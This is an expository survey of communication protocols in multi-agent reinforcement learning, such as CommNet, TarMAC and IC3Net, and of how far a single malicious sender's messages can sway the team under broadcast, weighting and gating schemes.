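# Communication protocols in multi-agent reinforcement learning and their robustness to malicious messages

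## How learning agents exchange messages, and how a message can be malicious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed, to collect more reward. In current systems, the policy is nearly always a neural network. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several agents acting in the same environment at the same time, such as warehouse robots or cars at a junction. In the cooperative case, all the agents share one reward.

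Agents in such a team usually see only part of the world. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with Predator-Prey, a common test game in which several predators search a square grid for a prey that does not move. Each predator has a short range of vision, and the team's reward grows with the number of predators that reach the prey. Predators that cannot communicate waste time searching cells a teammate has already found empty. If they can communicate, the one that finds the prey sends the others the prey's position, and they head straight there. Messages also help because all the agents learn at once. From each agent's viewpoint, the environment keeps changing as its teammates change, and messages about what they see and intend make those changes easier to follow.

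Programmers used to write the content of agents' messages by hand, but now the agents more commonly learn it. A learned message is typically a list of real numbers that one agent's network outputs and another's takes as input. Training adjusts both networks until the numbers help the team earn reward, and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting messages as opaque and difficult to interpret or verify, which becomes a problem when someone falsifies them.

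Under centralised training with decentralised execution, developers train the whole team together, typically in a simulator, and each agent then acts on what it has observed and received. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the most commonly applied approach. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it broadly, allowing training to use any information that the agents will lack later, including one another's policies. Communication can make execution less than fully decentralised, since an agent that waits for a message from every teammate is not fully acting alone. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, class the early system CommNet as centrally executed because its agents share so much data so often, whereas Chen and colleagues count it as compatible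 with decentralised execution.

The training half of the arrangement matters more for security. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical case, in which agents receive only honest messages during training and the attacker appears after deployment. Agents trained this way get no reward for discounting a message.

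### The formal model

The usual mathematical description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, give a version general enough to cover every protocol discussed below. At each time step the environment is in some state, and each agent i receives an observation that reveals part of it. Write τᵢ for the history of everything agent i has observed and done, mᵢ for the message it sends, and cᵢ for the combined message it receives. In slightly simplified notation, a team of nine then has these parts:

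- an action policy for each agent, pᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, cᵢ), which gives the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ in view of its history and its incoming message;
- a message policy for each agent, vᵢ(mᵢ | τᵢ, cᵢ), which gives the probability that it sends mᵢ in view of the same two things;
- a protocol, C(cᵢ | m₁, …, m₉, i), which turns all the outgoing messages into what agent i receives.

The agents' joint actions move the environment to a new state and yield a shared reward r. The agents are trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

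The protocol is written as a probability because a channel may lose or garble messages at random. Without such faults, it is a deterministic function. It determines which agents receive a message and how each receiver combines the messages it gets. Because the message policy takes cᵢ as an input, what an agent sends can depend on what it has just received, so a message can influence agents beyond its original recipients.

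How far a message travels before the agents act depends on the number of messaging rounds. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) splits each time step into a messaging stage followed by an action stage, and lets the messaging stage repeat k times, with each repetition counting as one round. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) point out in *Finding the Weakest Link* that agents in RIAL (Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning) exchange one message from a fixed set between time steps, while CommNet runs several rounds of real-valued messages within a single step.

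### Three protocols

In many protocols the combined message is a weighted sum,

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of agent j's message in what agent i receives. The zeros in this table of weights show who cannot hear whom. Take nine agents standing in a three-by-three grid and number them row by row, so that agent 1 has a corner, agent 5 the centre and agent 9 the opposite corner.

Under broadcast, each agent sends its message to all the others, so wᵢⱼ may be non-zero for every pair. Each of the nine agents sends its message to eight others and receives eight in return, so one round takes 72 deliveries. If each agent takes a plain average of the messages it receives, every weight is 1/8.

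In many-to-one messaging, many agents send to a single receiver. The receiver may act on the messages itself. For example, agents 1 to 8 could be sensors and agent 9 the controller that reads them, in which case only c₉ has any content and a round takes eight deliveries. Alternatively, the receiver is a hub, which computes a combination h = f(m₁, …, m₉) and sends each agent a message cᵢ = gᵢ(h). Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, call the hub a proxy, and describe proxies that send every agent the same message and proxies that prepare a separate one for each. If the hub is outside the team, nine messages go in and nine come out. Every agent's input can still depend on every other agent's message, as under broadcast, but all of this information passes through the hub. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues regard this as a strong requirement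 because every agent needs a perfect connection to the hub, which they consider realistic in a warehouse but much less so for a fleet of drones.

In neighbourhood aggregation, each agent combines messages only from the agents linked to it. The weight wᵢⱼ is zero whenever j is outside N(i), the set of agent i's neighbours. The combination may be a sum, a mean, a maximum, or a sum with learned weights. Suppose each agent in the grid is linked to the agents directly above, below, left and right of it. Agent 1 then receives messages from agents 2 and 4, while agent 5 receives them from four others. Each round needs only 24 deliveries, but information from agent 1 takes four rounds to reach agent 9. Wittner notes this trade-off in general, saying that a sparse graph saves computation but can delay access to information from further away.

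### What an attacker can change

Messages can fail to arrive intact even without an attacker. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that cope with lost messages, random noise, and channels that add several messages together. An attacker, by contrast, alters a message to achieve a particular effect.

A compromised sender is a team member whose outgoing messages an attacker controls. Xue and colleagues model it by giving the agent a third policy, which produces a false vector δ. The agent then sends either mⱼ + δ or a blend, (1 − ω)mⱼ + ωδ, where ω sets how much of the honest message survives. They train this third policy to minimise the team's total reward, with a penalty for straying far from the honest message. Apart from the false messages, the agent goes on behaving exactly as it did before. A Byzantine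 sender has more freedom, since it may deviate from the protocol in any way at all, for example by sending one thing to agent 2 and another to agent 4. (Xue and colleagues use "Byzantine failure" more loosely, for the assumption that agents do not know for certain who is malicious.)

In a channel attack, the sender and receiver are both honest, and the attacker alters the message in transit. Encryption is the obvious defense, but Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't stop an attacker who has hacked the sender and changes the message before it leaves. The literature does not always separate attacks in transit from attacks inside the sender. The 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues instead distinguishes altering an existing message from composing a new one. It therefore groups the attack of Xue and colleagues with interception on the network, as alteration, even though the attacker there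 operates from inside a team member.

An attacker can also mount a single-victim attack, which changes only the messages that one chosen agent receives. Sun and colleagues let the attacker rewrite up to C of the victim's N − 1 incoming messages at every step, with C less than half of N − 1. In a team of nine, that means at most three of eight messages. They justify this limit by arguing that taking over each channel takes resources and that corrupting a majority would likely attract notice. This assumption is reasonable for nine drones with separate radios, but weaker where a single break-in exposes every link, as it might if all the traffic ran through one hub.

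Researchers disagree more about how large an alteration to allow. Standen and colleagues, in the 2026 attack paper, cap the distance between the false message and the true one. They also assume that an attacker finds it harder to stay hidden when altering more messages or attacking in a larger share of time steps. The cap on distance comes from work on images, where people can't see a small enough change. Sun and colleagues object that replacing one word in a sentence can be a large change numerically and still look innocent, so they allow arbitrary replacement. According to the 2023 survey, people may be unable to read learned messages anyway, which removes much of the reason for an attacker to keep changes small. That argument seems right for human observers, but a software filter can flag an unusual vector without understanding it.

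Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the agents' networks and can calculate which change to a message would most alter an action, while a black-box attacker has to work this out without access to the networks. Xue and colleagues consider the white-box case too idealistic for many real settings, but the 2026 attack paper uses it to find the worst case. The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attacker, one retrained or redesigned against that defence.

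How often an attack changes its victims' actions indicates little about how much it harms the team. Standen and colleagues showed this in 2026 with a simulation of up to 20 cars crossing four junctions, in which the cars shared their observations and the attacker interfered in roughly a quarter of the time steps. An older rule for choosing which cars to attack and when changed the victim's action every time, but the number of collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. Their own attack made these choices based on how strongly the incoming messages could push a car towards a damaging action. It changed the victim's action 99 per cent of the time and caused 13.55 collisions.

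### Why a false message is harder to notice than a strange action

Instead of sending a false message, an attacker could make a team member act strangely, for example by driving it into a teammate's path. Sun and colleagues observe that such an agent itself earns less reward, which reveals the attack. A false message does not change the sender's visible behaviour. The harm appears in the agent that acts on the message, so an observer looking for the fault will naturally start there.

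Partial observation makes malicious messages harder to detect. A message is useful to an agent mainly when it describes something the agent cannot see, and therefore cannot check. A predator that receives the message "the prey is in the far corner" can check it only by going there, and if the message is false, the attack has already caused a wasted trip. Some protocols also discard evidence, since an agent that receives only the average of eight messages cannot tell which of them was odd.

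Concealment has limits, though, because honest agents often report overlapping information, and a receiver that gets their messages separately can compare them. Sun and colleagues base their defence on this overlap.

### Reach, weight and rounds

In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues said they believed a malicious broadcast should be highly effective because it can affect all agents simultaneously, but neither of the two studies of malicious communication they had found used broadcast. Their suggestion concerns only a message's reach, which is the number of honest agents whose state or action it can affect after a given number of rounds. Agent 1's message has a reach of eight after one round of broadcast, but a reach of one if it is sent to a single receiver that doesn't pass the information on.

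The damage a malicious message does also depends on its weight, which is its share in what the receiver computes from all incoming messages. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves according to the average of the coordinates its teammates send. With eight senders, each message has a weight of 1/8, so a position that is wrong by 80 metres shifts the average by 10 metres. If the error is capped at 8 metres, the shift is at most 1 metre. Without a cap, a low weight is poor protection because the attacker can send a more extreme position.

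The weights that agents give to messages can vary. Liu and colleagues describe ADMAC, a defence in which each receiver scores the reliability of every message between 0 and 1 and multiplies the message's influence on its action by that score. Computing weights from the messages themselves can also help an attacker who can craft a false message that gets a high weight.

Over successive rounds, a message reaches more agents, but its weight shrinks as it travels. Each round carries its influence one hop, or one link of the communication graph. In the grid, a false message from agent 1 reaches two agents after one round, five after two, seven after three and all eight others after four. A false message from agent 5, in the centre, reaches four agents in the first round and all eight by the second. If every agent averages its neighbours' messages and passes the average on, agent 1's message has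 a weight of 1/3 at agent 2, which has three neighbours, and 1/6 at agent 3, which has two neighbours and receives it only through agent 2.

These fractions measure how far a message moves a receiver's input. The effect on the receiver's action can be larger or smaller, because a neural network's output does not change in proportion to its input. A very small change in input may be enough to switch the action of an agent that values two actions almost equally, while a large change may not affect an agent that strongly prefers one action.

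## Broadcast by averaging: CommNet, and why broadcast became common

CommNet is about the simplest broadcast protocol. Every agent sends its internal state to every other agent, and each receiver takes an unweighted average of the states it receives. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced it in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* for teams whose members all receive the same reward. They reasoned that when agents share a reward, giving each its own controller is equivalent to controlling them all with one large neural network, so they built that network. Messages are connections inside it, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

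### One time step in CommNet

Take the nine agents of the grid and let each hear all the others. An encoder r, in most of the tasks a single-layer network, turns agent i's observation oᵢ into a list of numbers called its hidden state, hᵢ(0) = r(oᵢ). No messages have arrived yet, so the communication vector cᵢ(0) is zero. The agent then repeats two operations, where J is the number of agents:

hᵢ(k+1) = fₖ(hᵢ(k), cᵢ(k))

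cᵢ(k+1) = (1/(J − 1)) × the sum of hⱼ(k+1) over all agents j other than i

The module fₖ is a small neural network that computes a new hidden state from the old one and the incoming communication vector. The next communication vector is the mean of the other agents' new hidden states, so the hidden state doubles as the message. After K steps, a decoder turns hᵢ(K) into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. (The published equations leave it unclear whether K = 2, a common setting in the experiments, gives one or two exchanges of non-zero averages before the agents act. A round, below, is one such exchange.)

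In the simplest version of the module, the new hidden state is σ(H hᵢ + C cᵢ), where H and C are learned matrices and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The same C applies to every incoming message, so a CommNet agent cannot learn to give agent 2's messages more weight than agent 1's, and reordering the senders does not change the result.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe a recurrent version, in which agents exchange averages once per time step and carry their hidden states over to the next. In a local version, each agent averages only the states of agents within a certain range.

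### What one message weighs

In a team of J agents, each message has a weight of 1/(J − 1) in every receiver's average, hence the 1/8 for nine agents. Suppose agent 1 is a compromised sender and transmits x instead of its true hidden state. Agent 2 then computes

c₂ = (x + S)/8

where S is the sum of the seven honest messages from agents 3 to 9. An attacker who wants this average to equal some chosen vector t solves for x:

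x = 8t − S

This has a solution for every t, however far t is from anything the honest agents sent. The weight of 1/8 only determines how much the attacker must change the message. Moving the average by a distance d takes a change of 8d, or 99d in a team of 100. CommNet does not check the size of a message, so the attacker can make that change.

Agent 1 needs to know S to hit t exactly, but not to push the average in a chosen direction. If it adds δ to its honest message, that one broadcast shifts the average at all eight honest agents by δ/8, whatever the others sent.

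Suppose the seven honest senders transmit 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 in one position of the vector. If agent 1 sends 5, the average is 5. If it sends 805, the average is 105, and a larger value would raise it further. The median, the middle value in order of size, would be 5 in both cases, because a single extreme value can only shift the middle by a place or so among the honest values.

A cap on the magnitude of messages would limit the shift, but only if the receiver applies it. Some network layers keep an honest agent's output within a fixed range, but an attacker who writes the message directly bypasses those layers.

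The figure of 1/8 can also understate a message's influence. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined messages between trained agents in a traffic task, many of the vectors were close to zero, and the rest fell into distinct clusters. They suggest that the shared channel encourages this, since agents that all transmit at once make each other's messages harder to pick out. If seven of eight messages are nearly zero, the eighth supplies almost the whole average, and receivers have learned to react to averages of about that size. An attacker may then need only to send an ordinary-looking message at the wrong moment. Xue and colleagues later trained attackers against CommNet teams, among others.

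### What later rounds add

Under broadcast, a false message reaches all eight honest agents in the first round. Later rounds can still increase its effect, because honest agents pass it on.

A simple rule in place of the trained module shows by how much. Under this rule, each agent's new state is half its old state plus half the incoming average. If agent 1's message is off by the same δ in every round, each honest agent's state is off by δ/16 after one round. In the second round, each honest agent receives the false message again, along with messages from seven honest agents whose states are now off by δ/16. Its state ends up off by 31δ/256, about 12 per cent of δ and nearly double the first-round error. If agent 1 falsifies only its first message and then sends what it would have sent without an attack, each honest agent's state is still off by 15δ/256 after the second round, almost as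 much as after the first.

If eₖ is the error after k rounds, the rule gives eₖ₊₁ = (15/16)eₖ + δ/16, and so

eₖ = (1 − (15/16)ᵏ) δ

The error climbs towards δ, passing half of it after 11 rounds and 92 per cent after 40. One agent that never adjusts eventually moves the whole team by the full δ, although its weight in any single average is at most 1/8.

A trained CommNet does not average as evenly as this, and with one or two rounds per time step the build-up is small. The recurrent version is more vulnerable because its hidden states carry over from one time step to the next, and an episode in the traffic task lasts 40 steps. Fresh observations would help correct the honest agents' hidden states, but how much depends on what the module learned in training.

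### The 2016 experiments

Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tested CommNet on a game that is hard to win without communicating. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers at once, and the reward grows with the number of different levers pulled. Each agent sees only its own identity number. CommNet agents covered 94 per cent of the levers on average when trained by reinforcement learning, and 99 per cent when trained on correct answers. The same network with its messages set to zero covered 59 per cent. Choosing levers uniformly at random would cover 67 per cent, so the silent agents had learned nothing useful.

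The traffic task became a standard test for later systems. Cars enter a junction on a 14-by-14 grid, at most ten at a time, and each can only drive on or brake. A car sees the cells immediately around it but can send messages to every other car. A run fails if any two cars collide within 40 steps. The researchers trained each system five times from different random starting points, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the failure rate in per cent.

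| Version of the task (type of module) | No communication | Discrete symbols | CommNet, broadcast | CommNet, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction, up to 10 cars (feed-forward) | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 | – |
| One junction, up to 10 cars (simple recurrent) | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 | – |
| One junction, up to 10 cars (LSTM, a recurrent network with longer memory) | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | – |
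| Two one-way roads, up to 5 cars (feed-forward) | 15.8 ± 12.5 | 1.1 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | – |
| Four linked junctions, up to 20 cars (simple recurrent) | 26.9 ± 6.0 | 28.2 ± 5.7 | 22.5 ± 6.1 | 21.1 ± 3.4 |

Broadcasting helps a lot on a single junction. The benefit grew as the researchers narrowed the cars' vision, and cars that could see nothing around them still got through without a collision 90 per cent of the time. The evidence is much weaker on the four-junction map, where CommNet's lead over no communication is 4.4 points, less than one standard deviation, and the local version's lead over broadcast is 1.4 points. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe the local version as the best performer there, but with five runs each, the two are better read as a tie. A tie still matters because it means twenty cars lost nothing measurable by ignoring the distant ones.

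In a combat game, five agents fought five scripted opponents that shared their vision with one another. CommNet won 44 to 50 per cent of games, depending on the module, against 34 to 44 per cent without communication. Results varied widely between runs, by 12 to 13 points. With ten agents on each side, communication raised the win rate from 30.5 to 45.4 per cent. An ordinary fully connected network that took in all the observations and put out all the actions won at most 20 per cent of combat games, so letting information flow between agents did not help by itself. CommNet's repeated, shared structure seems to have made the flow learnable.

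### DIAL and RIAL

Jakob Foerster and colleagues published two other broadcast systems in the same year, both with much smaller messages. In RIAL, sending a message is one more action, and the agent learns which message to send from the rewards that follow. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) describes DIAL (Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning), in which each agent's network outputs a value for every available action and a real number as its message. The message goes into the other agents' networks at the next time step, and during training, corrections flow back along the same path to the sender. After training, a separate unit rounds the number to a single bit.

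Rounding limits a compromised sender far more tightly than CommNet does, because the sender can only choose between 0 and 1. It can still do harm if receivers have learned to brake on a 1 and drive on a 0, but it cannot outweigh the others by sending a large value. The discrete version of CommNet in the table has a similar limit, but each receiver learns only which symbols at least one teammate sent, so a compromised sender can make any symbol appear, whatever the size of the team. It cannot erase a symbol that an honest agent has sent.

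### How many systems broadcast

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, sorted 41 systems by who may talk to whom. They place 17 under full communication, in which every pair of agents is connected. Their overview table lists 20 in this category because it includes three systems with separate groups of senders and receivers, which they class elsewhere as partly connected.

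Only 11 of the 17, about a quarter of all the systems in the survey, are clear cases of broadcast in the sense used here. Of the other six, four pass all messages through a hub, and two involve only two agents, so broadcasting is the same as sending to a chosen partner. But several systems that Zhu and colleagues put in other categories also broadcast whenever they send. In IC3Net, a successor to CommNet, each agent decides whether to transmit to everyone or to nobody, and SchedNet picks a few agents at a time to send to all the others. Broadcast is the most common single arrangement in the survey, but it never had a majority. In the 2022 version, Zhu and colleagues put 13 of 32 systems under full communication, almost the same share.

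More recent evidence is patchier. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods built on graph neural networks, which compute over explicit links between agents. Six of the methods connect all the agents through a hub, though two of these do so only during training. The other six link only nearby agents. None uses direct broadcast among all agents, but graph networks are a natural choice for selective links, so the sample is biased against broadcast.

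Some small teams still use broadcast. The 2025 system of Contractor and colleagues places one agent in each of up to three subnets of a simulated company network, and the agents can warn each other of intruders with one-bit DIAL messages. Scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better. On the largest network, the system averaged −26.4, compared with −43.4 for agents trained with QMix, a method that uses information about the whole network. Longer messages did not improve performance. The advantage over QMix may be partly due to an added rule that makes an extra investigative action available to an agent when it receives any message. In an earlier test without that rule, DIAL did slightly worse than QMix.

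### Why designers chose it

Of the reasons broadcast became common, ease of training is the most closely tied to CommNet's design. If agent 5 crashes because agent 1's message was unhelpful, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, traces the error through the average and adjusts agent 1's encoder. Backpropagation can't directly adjust a decision about whether to send a message, because that is a yes-or-no choice. Agents must learn it by trial and error, or through approximations that Zhu and colleagues note need extra tuning. Ease of training therefore explains why designers fix the links in advance, but not why they link every pair of agents. Only 12 of the 24 systems in the survey that train messages by backpropagation between agents use full communication, and RIAL broadcasts even though it passes no corrections between agents.

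With fixed links, agents also don't have to learn whom to message. An agent with eight teammates has 256 possible sets of recipients, and the nine agents together have 2⁷² possible patterns of links. Learning to choose among them requires a separate training signal. ATOC, for example, estimates how much better an action chosen with a message is than one chosen without it, and trains a classifier on the difference. Broadcast saved designers this work, but it can perform worse than learned links. Zhu and colleagues report that MAGIC, which learns its links, outperformed CommNet on the traffic task.

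CommNet can handle changing team sizes because it divides by J − 1 and gives every agent a copy of the same network. In the traffic task, cars joined and left throughout each run, whereas the fully connected network needed a fixed number of agents in a fixed order. This flexibility comes from averaging rather than broadcasting. The local version handles arrivals and departures just as well, while systems that concatenate incoming messages, as DIAL and RIAL do, need a larger input for every extra sender. Averaging also makes each message's weight depend on the number of agents, so the weight is 1/9 with ten cars on the map and 1 with two.

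A designer who does not know which agent will need which fact can have every agent send everything to everyone. This is a sensible default when agents see little, which is also when communication helped most in the traffic task. However, CommNet loses information by averaging the messages. Eight hidden states become one vector of the same length, and many different sets of messages produce the same average. Concatenating the messages would keep all the information, but Zhu and colleagues observe that researchers have tried this only with a few agents and short messages.

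The small size of the early tests probably explains more than any of these. Zhu and colleagues point out that the 2016 systems ran with few agents and left efficient communication as an open question. Broadcast among J agents takes J(J − 1) deliveries per round, which is 72 for nine agents, 380 for twenty and 3,540 for sixty. The tests in the 2026 comparison fit this explanation loosely. The largest teams, of 50 to 60 agents, all used methods that link nearby agents, and no hub-based method was tested with more than 27. But several nearby-agent methods were tested on ten agents or fewer, so size cannot be the only reason for choosing local links.

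Radio gives a physical reason to broadcast, because a single transmission reaches every receiver in range. Nine drones therefore need nine transmissions per round instead of 72. But a shared channel can carry only a limited number of transmissions at once, which is why SchedNet rations them, and limited range favours local links. Radio probably influenced few of these designs. In the 2022 survey, only two of the 32 systems dealt with a shared medium, and neither was CommNet, DIAL or RIAL.

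### What broadcast costs

CommNet's agents in the traffic task had hidden states of 50 numbers. In a team of nine, one round of broadcast delivers 72 messages, or 3,600 numbers, which is about 115,000 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. One-bit messages would take 72 bits. Most simulated tasks don't penalize communication, and 23 of the 41 systems surveyed by Zhu and colleagues place no explicit limit on it. A designer who trains only for reward in such a simulator has no reason to send less.

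Irrelevant messages can do harm even when bandwidth is unlimited. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues argue that what distant agents observe is often of no use to the receiver and adds misleading context. Under plain averaging, a warning from the car ahead carries the same weight as a report from a car three junctions away, and every additional sender dilutes the warning. CommNet's agents seem to have learned to compensate by staying nearly silent, so that an occasional message stands out. TarMAC instead lets the receiver set the weights. Other systems send fewer messages. Zhu and colleagues report that NDQ, which filters messages by how informative they are, cuts 80 per cent of them.

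### A malfunctioning agent in a team that broadcasts

*Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (Pina and De Silva, 2025) tested what happens when one member of a broadcasting team malfunctions. Four agents had 100 steps to cut down twelve trees, each of which needed between one and four agents to stand on its cell at the same time. Every agent broadcast ten numbers computed from its observation and received the other three agents' messages side by side instead of as an average. Pina and De Silva used two training methods, each with and without communication. After 500,000 steps of training, agent 1 began to act at random. In one version it recovered at 800,000 steps, and in the other it never did.

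Every team's rewards fell abruptly when the fault began. When agent 1 recovered, all the teams recovered too, and those that communicated did so faster. When agent 1 did not recover, neither did any team, although the communicating teams stayed slightly ahead. All four agents' messages had been similar before the fault, but by the end of training agent 1's looked very different from its teammates'. Pina and De Silva conclude that the faulty agent's messages probably confused the others, which could not tell whom to trust.

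The results support that conclusion only weakly. Teams without messages failed in the same way and did slightly worse. A simpler possible cause is that on average a quarter of the trees need all four agents, and an agent moving at random will rarely be in the right place. The fault replaced Agent 1's actions, but its messages still truthfully encoded what it saw. They probably looked odd because it had wandered away from the group.

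In a test closer to an attack on the messages themselves, Pina and De Silva applied a fixed transformation, the inverse discrete cosine transform, to the agents' messages before delivery. The team still learned the task when agent 1 recovered, and they infer that agent 1 had learned to rely mainly on its own observations. It may equally have learned to read the transformed messages, since the transformation is always the same and loses no information. Agents can adapt to a fixed distortion while they are still training, but they would have a much harder time with a sender that changed its messages in response to them or appeared only after training had ended.

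## Broadcast with receivers that weigh messages: TarMAC

TarMAC (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication) keeps CommNet's broadcast but replaces the plain average of messages with a weighted one, whose weights change from moment to moment. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) motivate this change with the example of a search-and-rescue team in which one robot reports smoke in the kitchen. A firefighting robot needs that report and a bomb-disposal robot does not, but CommNet would give the report the same weight for both robots.

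### Signatures, queries and weights

A TarMAC message has two parts. The value vⱼ carries the content, and the signature kⱼ encodes what sort of receiver the content is for. Sender j broadcasts both to everyone. Receiver i computes a query qᵢ from its own hidden state, encoding what it currently needs, and scores each message by how well its query matches the signature:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries (16 in the experiments). A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the receiver adds up the values using those weights:

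wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Both sums include the receiver's own message. Das and colleagues found that this helps an agent that has already reached its goal and needs nothing from the others. Backpropagation trains the signatures, queries and values from the task reward alone, without labels for which messages are relevant.

In one test, four agents searched a picture for assigned colours. Agent 4 was looking for blue. When agent 2 passed over a blue patch, agent 4 began giving agent 2's messages a high weight, and it later reached the patch. Agent 2's messages probably encoded the colour in the signature and the coordinates in the value.

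Weighting helped most when agents had different goals. When all four agents looked for red on the larger map, TarMAC and plain averaging both succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time. When their target colours differed, TarMAC succeeded 85.8 per cent of the time and averaging 82.4, but this is weak evidence because the standard errors were above 2 points. On a traffic task with four linked junctions and up to 20 cars, CommNet succeeded in 78.9 per cent of runs, TarMAC with one round of communication in 84.6 and TarMAC with two rounds in 97.1, so the second round contributed more than the weighting.

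### How a malicious sender competes for weight

Suppose agent 5 in the team of nine receives eight messages and, for simplicity, leaves out its own. If all eight have the same score, each has a weight of 1/8, as in CommNet. If agent 1's score exceeds the other seven by 3, its weight becomes

e³/(e³ + 7) = 20.1/27.1 ≈ 0.74

and the other seven share the remaining 0.26. Only the differences between scores matter, and a modest lead goes a long way:

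| Agent 1's lead in score | Weight of agent 1's message | Weight of each other message |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.007 | 0.142 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.006 |

The first row shows the case TarMAC was designed for, in which a sender with nothing useful to offer gets under 1 per cent of the weight. But the weights depend on both the sender and the receiver, as Das and colleagues point out, and the sender writes the signature. A compromised sender can therefore write a signature to win weight, whatever its value contains.

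The formula doesn't limit the length of a signature. If agent 1's signature scores 1 at agent 5 while the others score 0, tripling every entry in it raises the score to 3 and the weight from 0.28 to 0.74, and the honest reports lose most of their weight. A reported position that is wrong by 80 metres then shifts agent 5's combined message by 59 metres, compared with 10 under plain averaging. Moving CommNet's average by a distance D required changing a report by 8D, but here 1.35D is enough, so a filter that looks for unusual content could miss the change.

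The attacker does face a difficulty that it does not face in CommNet, because its broadcast carries a single signature and the eight receivers have different queries. If agent 6's query is the exact opposite of agent 5's, a signature that scores 3 at agent 5 scores −3 at agent 6. With the other messages scoring 0, agent 1's message gets a weight of 0.74 at agent 5 and 0.007 at agent 6. Agents looking for the same thing probably have similar queries, so a single signature could score high with all of them. A Byzantine sender could also avoid the problem by sending each receiver a different signature.

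Even at a low weight, the message has a reach of eight. Softmax weights never fall to zero, which Das and colleagues call "leakage". They worried about an agent revealing information to competitors, but leakage also lets false content through. At a weight of 0.007, a value must be about 140 times as large to have the same effect as at full weight, and an attacker can send such a value unless the receiver caps it. Attention can suppress a useless sender largely because that sender does not try to regain influence.

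With two rounds, each agent uses the first combined message to update its hidden state, then computes a new query, signature and value from that state. A false message in the first round can therefore change both what honest agents look for and what they send in the second. Xue and colleagues later measured the effect of an attack on trained TarMAC teams and trained a message filter to counter it.

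Part of the problem comes from the softmax, which gives the weights a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a variant that maps each score separately to a weight between 0 and 1. A malicious sender can still raise its own weight to nearly 1, but it can't lower the weights of other messages. The change was meant to address TarMAC's poor training in some experiments, not to defend against attacks.

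### IC3Net: the sender decides whether to broadcast

IC3Net puts the choice at the other end. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave each agent a gate gⱼ, which is 1 if the agent broadcasts and 0 if it stays silent. A small network computes the gate from the sender's own hidden state, and each receiver gets

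cᵢ = (1/(J − 1)) C × the sum of gⱼhⱼ over all agents j other than i

where C is a learned matrix and J the number of active agents. The agents learn the gate by trial and error, from their individual rewards.

The gate was meant for agents with conflicting interests. In a version of Predator-Prey where the prey could also send messages and earned reward until a predator found it, the prey learned to stay silent. Predators competing for reward stopped sending messages once they had reached the prey. Predators rewarded for cooperating kept their gates open almost all the time, and Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate at 1 in cooperative tasks. They fixed it at 1 in their traffic tests, so IC3Net's lead there (89.3 per cent success against CommNet's 54.3 on the medium version) must come from its individual rewards rather than its gate.

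Gating and weighting can work together. With ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, each rewarded for its own success, CommNet teams took 76.5 steps on average and IC3Net teams took 52.4. Das and colleagues added TarMAC's weights to IC3Net and reduced its average to 41.7 steps, or 35.6 with two rounds of communication.

The gate does not restrain a compromised sender, because it depends only on the sender's hidden state and the attacker controls what leaves the sender. The attacker can set g₁ = 1 to transmit whenever it likes, or g₁ = 0 to withhold a warning. It may even benefit when honest agents stay silent. If agents 2 to 8 are silent, agent 9 receives C x/8, where x is agent 1's false message, with no honest content to offset it. Agent 9 has learned to interpret such averages as one teammate speaking alone. A gate that lets the receiver choose whether to listen could block agent 1, but Singh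 and colleagues left that to future work.

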